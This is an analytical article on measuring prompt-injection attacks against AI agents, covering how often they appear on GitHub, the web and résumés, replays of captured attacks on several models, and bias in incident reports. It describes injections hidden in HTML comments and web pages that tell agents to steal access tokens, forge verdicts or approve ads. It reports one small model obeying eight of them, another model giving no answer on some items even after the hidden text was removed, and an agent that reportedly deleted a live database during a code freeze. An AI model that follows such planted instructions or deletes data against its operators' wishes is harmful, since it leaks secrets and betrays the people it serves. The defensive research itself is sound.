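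Security researchers also write text addressed to AI agents. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note to AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A count of all text addressed to agents would include this article, and a phrase search might also flag it because of the attacks it describes.

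### False alarms and missed attacks

Searching for phrases typical of prompt injections works badly on GitHub because programmers often discuss prompt injection there. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text by project owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. The false matches included 53 where the phrase was ordinary English, 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software that detects injections. On the web, where fewer pages are about software security, 43% of the matches in Common Crawl were real.

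Language models also made many mistakes, even with more context. Among the items that survived the template check, the stronger model labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of these were real. It put the other 11 real attacks in the category of text that steers what an agent writes. Anyone who relied on the model's labels would have overestimated the number of attacks by a factor of 24 and missed a quarter of the real ones.

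Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector finds every attack and wrongly flags only one harmless item in 10,000. With one attack per 3.3 million items, it would raise about 330 false alarms for each real attack. Researchers can remove false alarms by reading everything the detector flags, as Nakibly and Babo did with the last 5,251 items.

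Missed attacks are harder to deal with because nobody reviews the items a detector doesn't flag. The phrase search on the web misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. The GitHub study leaves out visible attacks, such as an instruction in the title of an issue. General-purpose detectors did badly on hidden text in résumés when Zhang and colleagues tested them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were manipulated. One detector found five of the 100 and another found seven. A third found 87, but it also flagged more than nine in ten of all the résumés.

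Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what their method misses by comparing it with a second detector. In the second detector, a model receives an image of the résumé and the text that software extracts from the résumé, and is prompted to identify any text missing from the image. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés.

| Result | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors raised an alarm | 517 | 100 | 100 |
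| Only the main detector did | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second detector did | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither did | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These results imply that about 724 of the résumés that at least one detector flagged are real cases, and that 86% of the main detector's alarms are correct. If that rate holds for the full collection, the 2,030 alarms represent about 1,750 manipulated résumés, or 0.89% of the collection.

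Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss cases. The number of missed cases is very uncertain. Finding no cases in 100 résumés gives a 95% upper bound of 3%, or about 1,800 of 61,151, so the two detectors could have missed more than twice as many cases as they found.

The overlap between the detectors suggests that far fewer cases were missed. The second detector caught about 76% of the real cases that the main one found. If it also caught 76% of those the main one missed, the 41 cases that only it found would imply about 13 more that neither found. This estimate assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, but both used GPT-5 and may miss the same cases. If a review of 1,000 more unflagged résumés found no hostile instructions, the upper bound on missed cases would fall from 1,800 to fewer than 200.

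### What security companies report

Security companies can also use telemetry, the data that their products collect from customers' systems. Because these data reflect what customers open, they could be closer to what agents encounter than an archive of web pages. But one company's customers are not a random sample of agent users, and companies tend to publish their most striking cases. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Unit 42 nor Google has estimated how common injections are on the public web.

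These reports are useful mainly because they document attacks a crawl might miss. Unit 42 describes a page that advertises military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contains hidden instructions for any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The page includes 24 versions of the attack, each concealed or worded differently, in case a filter stops some. A survey that counts injections rather than pages could therefore count this page 24 times instead of once. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a real ad checker.

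A script assembles some of the 24 versions in the visitor's browser, after a delay meant to outlast security scans. A scan that reads only the source the server sends can't find the finished text, but an agent with a real browser may receive it.

Unit 42 rates the severity of an attack by what the attacker intended, so it classes a hidden request to delete a database as critical. Google considered a similar attempt to delete files unlikely to succeed and grouped it with pranks and experiments. Both judgements are defensible, because Unit 42 rates the harm an attack would do if it worked, while Google also considers whether it would work. A count of "critical" attacks may therefore include some that pose little danger in practice.

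Other companies have described attempts to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week in April as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These cases show that people are trying such attacks, but calculating a rate would also require the number of pages the companies examined.

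### Attackers choose their targets

Attacks on GitHub are not spread evenly, which makes a rate per million items less useful. Nineteen of the 43 attacks (44%) targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which were among the first to use AI publicly to sort issues and review code. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular kind of agent that the project runs. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration.

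Google's gemini-cli project received four of the attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. The project's agents faced at least one attack per 7,200 items, about 450 times the average for GitHub. Microsoft's agent-framework project had three attacks among its first 7,177 items, or one in 2,400. These projects stand out partly because they were attacked, so their past rates probably overstate their future rates. Even so, the GitHub average would be a very poor estimate of how often their agents encounter attacks.

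Small projects are not necessarily safe. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist, 12 have fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, although several of these belong to the June account or to people who use coding agents on personal projects. Nakibly and Babo concluded that attackers don't operate in new repositories after finding no attacks in the introductory README files of 250,000 of them, but that sample is too small to support the conclusion. They found attacks in four README files among the two million most popular repositories, or two per million. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain no attacks about 60% of the time.

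Attackers also place text where only one kind of agent will look. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that customers uploaded to its computing platform to run proxy services. One script contained thousands of lines, in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that it was legitimate. A crawl of public web pages would probably miss this text, but an agent that checks uploaded code would read it every time.

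### From prevalence to encounters

How often an agent encounters injections depends on what it reads. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most visited domains and were concentrated on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should therefore encounter fewer than eight attacks per million pages. But job listing, shopping and web hosting sites had elevated rates, even among some of the more popular sites, so an agent that compares products or looks for jobs could encounter more.

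A small part of what agents read can also account for a large share of the injections they encounter. Suppose 99% of what a fleet of agents reads is web pages with the average rate of injections, and 1% is résumés, of which one in 1,400 contains hidden instructions. The résumés would then account for nearly half of the injections the fleet encounters.

How often an agent encounters injections also depends on what its software passes to the model. For an agent that doesn't receive HTTP headers, the rate on the web falls from 10.1 injections per million pages to at most 5.6. All 43 GitHub attacks were in HTML comments, so an agent whose platform removes those comments would encounter none of them.

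Crawl data can also undercount injections, because a website can recognize an AI agent and show it an injection while showing a crawler an ordinary page. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Common Crawl can't capture this. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, including most social media, although some agents spend much of their time on such pages. Nobody knows how common injections are on those pages, so it's unclear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

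Hostile text also tends to stay online. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the affected web pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still intact in November 2026. Seven of the eight deleted attacks disappeared when the account that had posted them removed its own repositories, and only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place. Old attacks matter little to an agent that reads each issue once, when it arrives, but an agent that searches old issues for context could encounter the same attack many times.

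A single scan also makes hostile text look more durable than it is, because text that stays up longer is more likely to be there on the day of the scan. Suppose one injection stays on the web for a year and twelve others appear for a month each, one after another. A scan on any day finds one long-lived injection and one short-lived one, although twelve of the year's thirteen were short-lived. The scan gives the right encounter rate for that day, but an agent running all year could face a much wider variety of attacks.

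The table shows how many items an agent would have to read, on average, to reach the 80 encounters in the running example. These averages hold if every injection reaches the model and the agent reads items of each kind at random.

| What the agent reads | Encounters per 10,000 items | Items for 80 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 0.003 | 265 million |
| Web pages | 0.08 | 10 million |
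| Issues and pull requests of gemini-cli | 1.4 | 580,000 |
| Résumés, counting only hidden instructions | 7 | 113,000 |

A company that screens 10,000 résumés a month could reach 80 encounters with hostile instructions in about a year. An agent that reads randomly chosen GitHub items at the same pace would need more than 2,000 years. For most agents, the quickest way to learn how they respond to real attacks is therefore to collect attacks that others have found and test the agents on them.

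## What happens when captured attacks are replayed

After collecting 43 GitHub attacks, Nakibly and Babo could replay each one on five models, for a total of 215 runs. Replaying attacks in a sealed test measures susceptibility much more directly than a log does, because the researchers know which injection they gave the model and see every outcome.

### The GitHub attacks

For each attack, Nakibly and Babo gave the model the title and raw text of the issue or pull request. They also gave it a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) for the kind of agent the attacker was targeting, such as one that labels new issues or one that reviews code. The model could ask to run shell commands, read files, add labels or post comments. These tools were mock versions that only recorded the request. Nine of the items were no longer online in their original form, so Nakibly and Babo rebuilt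 them from the title and the hidden text.

Each model also received every item with the hidden comments removed. An action counted as compliance only if the model took it when the comments were present and did not take it when they were removed. This control matters because a model can do what an attacker wants even without an injection. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B met the attacker's goal in 34% of code reviews with a simple injection and in 13% with no injection. Without a control, the full 34% would have been attributed to the injection.

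One control run per item is a weak check, though. If a triage agent would add a certain label half the time even without the attack, there is a 25% chance that it adds the label in the attacked run but not in the control, which would look like compliance. To limit such errors, Nakibly and Babo manually reviewed every response their judge had labelled compliant. Because the judge, gpt-5.6-terra, was also one of the five models tested, they also searched the remaining responses for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels.

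Four of the five models never carried out an injected instruction. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks, seven fully and one partly. In one attack on OpenAI's Codex project, the model tried to contact the attacker's server and print the environment variables, where automated workflows often keep their access tokens.

| Attacker's goal | Attacks | gpt-5.6-luna complied |
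|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 4 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | 0 |

Forging a verdict was probably the easiest goal because it can take a single call to a tool that a triage agent uses routinely. The side jobs were harder in this test because 11 of the 16 came from the June account that wanted agents to star and follow its projects, and the mock agents had no tool for that except the shell.

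The gemini-cli attack that copies an access token failed against all five models, even though its author had studied the project's agent closely. Another attacker filed the same request twice with the project UltrafastSecp256k1, the second time with obfuscated characters to get past filters. Luna carried out the plain version but not the obfuscated one. That could be chance, since each version ran only once, but obfuscation may also make an instruction harder for a small model to follow.

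### How much 43 attacks can show

Eight failures in 43 attacks give a susceptibility of 19%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 33%. For the four models with no failures, the one-sided upper bound is 6.7%. Both calculations treat the attacks as independent, which they aren't. Nakibly and Babo's list groups attacks that hit the same repository on the same day with the same goal, and it also groups the 11 issues from the June account. Counting each group once leaves 28 attacks.

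| What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | 43 | 6.7% |
| Each group with the same day, repository and goal | 28 | 10% |
| Each target, with the June account as one | 22 | 13% |

The 10% bound is probably a little pessimistic, because attacks in a group don't always succeed or fail together. For example, luna obeyed only one of the two versions of the UltrafastSecp256k1 attack, though both are in the same group.

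Grouping raises luna's failure rate because the 11 issues that it ignored now count as one. Its eight failures fall into six to eight groups, depending on how many of three related attacks on Microsoft's Azure software it obeyed, so it failed in 21% to 29% of the groups. With so few groups, the interval is very wide, from a lower end of 8% if luna failed in six groups to an upper end of 49% if it failed in eight.

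A replay is better at comparing models than at measuring any one of them, because every model faces the same attacks. Luna failed on eight attacks that gpt-5.6-terra withstood, and terra failed on none that luna withstood. If the two were equally susceptible, the chance of all eight differences favoring the same model would be 1 in 128. If the eight amount to only six independent differences, the chance would be 1 in 32. This is fairly good evidence that luna is the weaker model, although it is slightly less strong because luna was the worst of five.

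We can learn little from the replay about how the other four models compare. Kaur recommends checking an attack on a model known to be vulnerable, and luna can serve as that model. Thirty-five of the 43 attacks worked on none of the models, so they may be too crude to work on any current model. The eight that worked on luna are a more demanding test. With no failures in eight attacks, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 31%, which is far too high to show that the model is safe.

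A larger collection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to give an agent a new ability. Two accounts wrote 569 of them. If a model resisted all 703, its susceptibility would appear to be below 0.43%, but counting each of those two accounts as one trial leaves at most 136 independent trials and raises the bound to 2.2%.

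### The web injections

Khodayari and colleagues replayed a broader sample on more models. They removed duplicate texts from their collection of web injections, drew 100 of the remaining texts at random and took one page for each. Thirteen models, two closed and 11 with public weights, then had to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Reviewers read every response to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising.

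| Format of the page | Injection succeeded | Model produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to what each format reveals. Most of the injections were hidden from human visitors, and a model that reads the HTML can see the markup that hides them. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the injected instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. This matters in practice because developers often convert pages to plain text, which is shorter and cheaper to process.

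Converting to plain text also removes injections in headers or markup, so some of the plain-text runs may have contained no attack. If so, 3.9% understates how often the models follow an injection that reaches them.

The three small models followed the injection in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other model classes. They made up less than a quarter of all runs but accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections. Luna was also the least resistant model in the GitHub replay, so two quite different experiments suggest that the cheapest models are the most vulnerable. Operators tend to use these models for work that runs on every new item.

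The large number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. A rate of 3.9% in 1,300 plain-text runs would have a 95% interval from 2.9% to 5.1% if every run were independent, but the runs used only 100 different injections. If each injection worked on either every model or none, the sample would amount to 100 trials, and the interval would run from about 1% to 10%. The same change would widen the interval for the small models' 8.0% rate from 5%–12% to about 4%–15%. For both rates, the correct interval width is somewhere between these two extremes.

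The sample also weights every distinct text equally, but agents encounter some texts more often than others. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, accounts for 23% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. A model that obeyed only this instruction might fail on one of the 100 sampled texts but in nearly a quarter of its encounters with injections. The sample could just as easily overstate the failure rate, if models have learned to ignore the common texts. To estimate susceptibility in real use, an operator would have to weight each result by how often the agent encounters that text.

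### What counts as resistance

In both replays, an attack counts as failed in any run where the model didn't follow the injection. The GitHub results show that the models avoided following it in very different ways.

| Model | Complied | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | 95% upper bound, answered runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 10.5% |
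| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 13.3% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6.7% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | not applicable |

Sonnet did the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 24 of the 27 runs where it answered, which is very clear evidence of resistance. Terra usually did the legitimate task without mentioning the injection. Opus returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs and never mentioned an injection in the other 21.

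Returning nothing keeps the access token safe, but it also leaves the bug report unlabeled. An outsider could therefore stop the agent from working on an item by hiding a suspicious sentence in it. In six runs, Opus still gave no answer after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text must have been enough to trigger the refusal.

Whether it is safe for a model to give no answer depends on what the surrounding software does next. If the software hands the item to a person, the attack has failed. If it retries, the attacker gets another attempt, and if it falls back on a cheaper model, that model may be one like luna. The replay stopped at the first response, so it doesn't show which of these would happen. The last column of the table therefore leaves out the runs without an answer, which doubles the bound for Opus.

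In the web replay, the errors occurred because many pages, as HTML or raw responses, were longer than a model could take in. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low success rates on these formats as resistance. But the errors explain only a small part of the gap with plain text. Without the failed runs, the success rate rises from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. This comparison would be misleading only if the pages that were too long also carried the most effective injections.

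For some attackers, an error or a refusal is a success. A site owner who wants to keep models from using a page, for example, succeeds whether the model writes random numbers or nothing. In the replay, only the random numbers counted as a success.

A warning doesn't prove resistance either. In six web runs, a model recognised the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed or by giving the requested output along with a warning about the page. Models pointed out an injection in 838 runs and obeyed it in 0.7% of those, compared with 1.7% of the runs without a warning. Part of that difference arises because the models that give more warnings are also the stronger ones. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, counts flagged injections as a subset of resisted ones, which is valid only if someone has checked that the agent didn't also do what the injection asked.

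Some outcomes fit no category. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) records failed calls to the model as unavailable and leaves them out of the total, so one of its results is 4 successes in 23 responses instead of 4 in 24. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections that arrive through search results, counts unresolved cases separately. For each combination of model and prompt, it confirmed no hijacks in 104 attacked cases but could not resolve four of them. The upper bound on susceptibility is 2.8% if all four were harmless and 8.6% if all four were hijacks, a difference that reporting only "0 of 104" would have hidden.

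### What the replays leave out

Each model in the GitHub replay gave one response per attack. The 6.7% bound therefore applies to the average chance of success in a single attempt, and a few attacks could still be dangerous. If one attack worked on Opus half the time and the other 42 never did, the replay would have a 50% chance of showing no successful attacks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which runs suspicious skills in a sandbox, similarly warns that one attempt without malicious behaviour does not show that a skill is harmless.

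Ten responses per attack would take little compute and reveal such cases. They would also give a success probability for each attack, which the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues requires as input. They wouldn't make up for having only 28 groups of attacks.

A replay that stops after one response also cuts off any attack that takes several steps. An agent might start by reading a file, as its legitimate task requires, and obey the injection on its next turn, but the replay would record no compliance. The replay can also record compliance when a model takes the first step of an attack but might have stopped before doing any damage.

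The differences between the mock agents and the real ones could matter most for the best attacks. A hidden note in Microsoft's agent-framework project tells the triage agent to output "allow_triage=true", which the project's workflow checks. The mock agent had a generic prompt and four generic tools, so the attacker's research into that workflow was mostly wasted. But a real project may have defences that the mock agent lacked. Nakibly and Babo therefore present their results as a sign that the attacks are more than theoretical, and don't predict how often they succeed in practice.

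The web replay resembles real agent use less closely, since the models only wrote summaries. A model that inserts random numbers into a summary might still refuse to email a stranger, and one that summarises faithfully might be easier to mislead over a long task with tools. Khodayari and colleagues expect that other tasks could produce higher or lower rates.

The reverse design puts invented attacks into real work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents doing real coding and personal tasks. Gray Swan inserted injections written by its Shade attacker at points where a stranger could have placed text, then had the model under test continue from there. The setting is much more realistic, although a model may behave oddly when continuing work that another model began. Replaying captured attacks inside records from the projects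 they targeted would test real attacks in real work, but those projects would have to cooperate.

Researchers can replay only the attacks they have found. All 100 web injections contained stock phrases from the search list, and 99% of the whole collection are direct orders to drop the current task. Developers have trained models against such orders for years. An injection in new wording would be more likely to work and less likely to be in the sample. This sampling bias may be small for some detectors, since *Confidently Wrong* found that the attacks two detectors missed were about as effective as those they caught. Nobody has made that comparison for the searches behind these two replays.

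An earlier replay showed that captured attacks can be weaker than ones researchers design. In 2025, several scientific papers turned out to contain hidden prompts asking AI reviewers for a positive review. For *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) inserted five of these prompts into two papers a conference had rejected and asked GPT-4o to review the papers. The prompts had no measurable effect on the review scores, but prompts the researchers wrote themselves raised the scores.

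Scores alone were a poor test of those prompts, because GPT-4o already gave the untouched papers 8 or more out of 10, so the scores had little room to rise. But one of the prompts also told the reviewer not to mention any negatives, and in a smaller trial GPT-4o listed weaknesses every time, which is better evidence that it ignored the instruction.

No one has yet replayed the résumés with the highest known rate of injections, which were studied by Zhang and colleagues. They did not test whether the hidden text changed any screening results, partly to avoid harming applicants or interfering with live systems. An offline test on anonymised copies would avoid both problems. If a model resisted all of the roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions, and these were independent, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate would be 2.1%. For the hidden lists of skills, researchers would have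 to measure how much removing the list changes the applicant's score.

Finally, a replay tests the models available at the time. The GitHub attacks date from October 2025 to September 2026, and Nakibly and Babo replayed them on the newest models they could get, including some that did not exist when most of the attacks appeared. The results help operators who are choosing a model now, though many deployed agents run older or smaller ones. The replay doesn't show whether any of the 43 attacks worked on the agent that first read it, which only the targeted projects could know, if somebody noticed at the time.

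## What incident reports and user complaints leave out

Nakibly and Babo found their 43 attacks by searching for them, while most people hear about prompt injection through incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Reports of such incidents are almost the only evidence of harm from injections in real use. But successful attacks and resisted ones become public for different reasons, so the share of reported attacks that succeeded is a poor estimate of how susceptible agents are.

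### From an encounter to a public report

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. The table adapts these filters to an injection that an agent has just read.

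| Step | Why a successful attack drops out | Why a resisted attack drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | The agent leaks data and reports only that the task is complete | The agent ignores the instruction and doesn't mention it |
| They recognise an attack | Strange output looks like a bug | A refusal looks like a bug |
| They report it | They fear blame or don't know whom to tell | Nothing happened that seems worth reporting |
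| Someone confirms it | Nobody reads the report, or the logs are gone | Nobody investigates an attack that did no harm |
| Someone publishes it | The company wants to protect its reputation | It isn't news |

Incident reports and user complaints miss data theft that nobody notices. To exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, an attacker only had to send the victim an email. Copilot could retrieve the email later, while working on a user's request. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got data out through an image that loaded automatically. The user didn't have to click on anything and would have noticed nothing to complain about.

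People who do notice something odd may blame the wrong cause. A user whose summary turns into random numbers, the result that the most common web injection is meant to produce, would probably assume that the model had malfunctioned. Conversely, an operator who took every complaint about a misbehaving agent as a sign of prompt injection would count too many attacks, because agents also fail without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, although no attacker was involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures without an attacker.

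Reporting an incident can also harm the person who reports it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage suppresses incident reports. An employee who gave an agent access to the company's email may have similar worries. The law does little to help. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires some developers and users of AI to report serious incidents, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law applies only to a handful of frontier developers.

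Reports then have to reach someone who checks them. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan warned the makers of Cline, a popular coding agent, that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, further messages over the next five weeks got no substantive reply, and the company acted only when Khan published the findings on 9 February.

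Evidence can also disappear. In *hackerbot-claw* (2026), Sharma describes an automated attacker that took over the GitHub repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The records of the attack disappeared when the repository went offline. Even in aviation, which has a long tradition of investigating accidents, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report.

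### Why the bias can run either way

Suppose agents with a susceptibility of 2% read 1,000 injections, obeying 20 and resisting 980. The table shows what the public would learn under two hypothetical sets of filters. In the first, successful attacks do obvious damage, so one in ten becomes public, while only one in 10,000 resisted attacks does. In the second, attackers steal data silently, so only one in 1,000 successful attacks becomes public. The agents also post public warnings about some of the attacks they recognise, so one in 100 resisted attacks becomes public.

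| | Conspicuous damage, silent resistance | Silent theft, public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that become public | 2 | 0.02 |
| Resisted attacks that become public | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Share of public cases that are successes | 95% | 0.2% |
| True susceptibility | 2% | 2% |

News coverage probably resembles the first column, because an injection that the agent ignored isn't newsworthy. A developer's own statistics may resemble the second. For example, OpenAI has said that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail, but it gave no counts, and known attacks can't include successes that nobody noticed.

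Statisticians call the general problem survivorship bias. In the best-known example, from the Second World War, the US military wanted to know where to add armour to its bombers. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the places where returning planes had the fewest bullet holes, because he reasoned that planes hit there had tended not to return. He could correct for the missing planes because the military knew how many had taken off. For prompt injection, nobody knows how many attacks agents have read, and the attacks missing from reports and complaints include both successes and failures.

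### Eleven cases and how they came to light

The cases below are among the better-documented from 2025 and 2026. In a demonstration, researchers attacked a product or a copy of it to show that the attack works, without harming anyone.

| How it came to light | Case | Type | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' tests | EchoLeak, an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Demonstration | Leaked data |
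| Researchers' tests | Email about restructuring materials, sent to ChatGPT (2025) | Demonstration | Obeyed in 50% of tests |
| Researchers' tests | Bug report on a copy of Cline's repository (January 2026) | Demonstration | Obeyed in every test |
| The victim | Malicious bug reports and code changes at Datadog (February–March 2026) | Real attack | Unclear whether an agent was involved |
| A security company's monitoring | Unauthorised release of Cline (February 2026) | Real attack | Probably obeyed |
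| A security company's monitoring | Fake advertisement for military glasses (March 2026) | Real attack | Unknown |
| Later review of logs | Two altered instruction files at ambient-code (February 2026) | Real attack | Refused both times |
| Later scan of GitHub | Fake update to the instructions of OpenAI's Codex labelling agent (April 2026) | Real attack | Unknown |
| Later scan of GitHub | Fake note from a reviewer at Microsoft's agent-framework (July 2026) | Real attack | Unknown |
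| Later scan of GitHub | Request to copy an access token at gemini-cli (July 2026) | Real attack | Unknown |
| Later scan of GitHub | Feature request with a secret backdoor at Kings_Herald, a small game (September 2026) | Real attack | Unknown |

The agent obeyed, or probably did, in four of the five cases where its response is known. But three of those four are demonstrations, and researchers rarely publish an attack that didn't work. The restructuring email's 50% success rate, for example, measures how dangerous that email was, not how often ChatGPT fails.

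Seven cases remain after excluding the demonstrations and Datadog, with one probable success, one refusal and five unknown outcomes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing cases. The simplest version makes no assumptions about the missing outcomes. If all five unknown attacks failed, the success rate is one in seven, or 14%. If all five succeeded, it is 86%. This wide range applies only to the seven attacks in the table, not to those that never came to light.

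None of the eleven cases began with a complaint from an ordinary user. Datadog, a software company, discovered the attacks on two of its own repositories. The attack Sharma describes hid shell commands in file names, a method that can work without fooling a language model.

#### The attack on Cline

The Cline case is the clearest example of a prompt injection that seems to have done harm, but the evidence about the agent is indirect. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to publish a version of Cline that also installed another agent, OpenClaw. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that this affected about 4,000 systems.

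Khan had shown on a copy of the repository that an injection in the title of a bug report could lead to the theft of such a token. In the real project, Khan saw only suspicious build failures between 31 January and 3 February. They showed signs of Cacheract, a public attack tool that Khan had written, but Khan couldn't tell from them how the attacker had got in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* so says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

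The security company StepSecurity detected the rogue version 14 minutes after its release. If the build failures mark the original break-in, the injection had by then gone unconfirmed for two weeks. An attacker who quietly kept the token might have left no trace except those failures. The case became well known because of what the attacker did afterwards, which has little to do with how well the agent resisted.

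The demonstration and the attack aren't independent cases either. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's test before it was published and reused it. An analyst estimating how often attackers discover such weaknesses on their own should not count both.

#### A refusal that became public

The attacks on ambient-code show that many conditions must be met before the public learns of a refusal. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous research agent, attacked at least seven projects on the site. At ambient-code, it replaced the file containing Claude's instructions for the project with instructions to alter the project's introduction, commit the change and post a fake approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, posted a warning, and refused again when the attacker tried a subtler version.

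Sharma, who works for StepSecurity, learned how Claude had reasoned from a summary in the project's public records, although the main log had been set to leave the reasoning out. Investigators had a reason to look through the attacker's activity because the attacker had also broken into other projects. A refusal in a private company's mailbox would probably have stayed unknown.

Claude's tools at ambient-code didn't allow it to change files, so part of the attack would have failed even if Claude had obeyed. If a report had recorded only the outcome, readers could not have told how much of the resistance came from the model and how much from the safeguards. Kumar and colleagues found no information about how the safeguards performed in the sources for 390 of their 487 records.

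The Next Web concludes from the two cases that the model's defences are inconsistent. That may be true, but the cases are weak evidence for it because Khan's tests used Claude Opus 4.5, while ambient-code used Sonnet 4.6, and the attacks differed in wording and placement.

#### Separating attacks from demonstrations

Headlines often blur the distinction between a demonstrated attack and one known to have harmed users. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* could lead a hurried reader to think a theft had occurred, and Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. Microsoft stated that no attacker had accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to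 a customer. This is a sensible rule, although a lack of documented harm is less reassuring than usual when an attack is designed to go unnoticed.

Some published attacks on agents don't involve prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email by faking a mouse click. That flaw is serious, but it is not evidence of whether the model follows instructions in the text it reads.

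Real attacks can also come from people doing research. For the 35 GitHub attacks posted from accounts that still exist, Nakibly and Babo found that the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old. Some of these people may have been looking for bugs to report. The targeted project's maintainers can't distinguish a successful probe from a malicious attack.

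### What incident databases contain

Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of sources and merged duplicates to get 487 records. Their registry covers many kinds of agent failures and vulnerabilities, not only prompt injection.

| How the event surfaced | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
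| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

In the first row, 84% of the recorded attacks did harm, whereas in the replay of the GitHub attacks, even the weakest model followed only 19%. The registry includes other kinds of attack, such as malicious software packages, which may succeed more often. But much of the gap is probably because registries seldom record failed attacks.

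The share of records with real harm depends mainly on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24% involved real harm. One researcher's website, Embrace the Red, was the main source for 75 of these records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Companies that encourage researchers to disclose vulnerabilities also appear more often, which can make a careful company look worse than a secretive one. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates.

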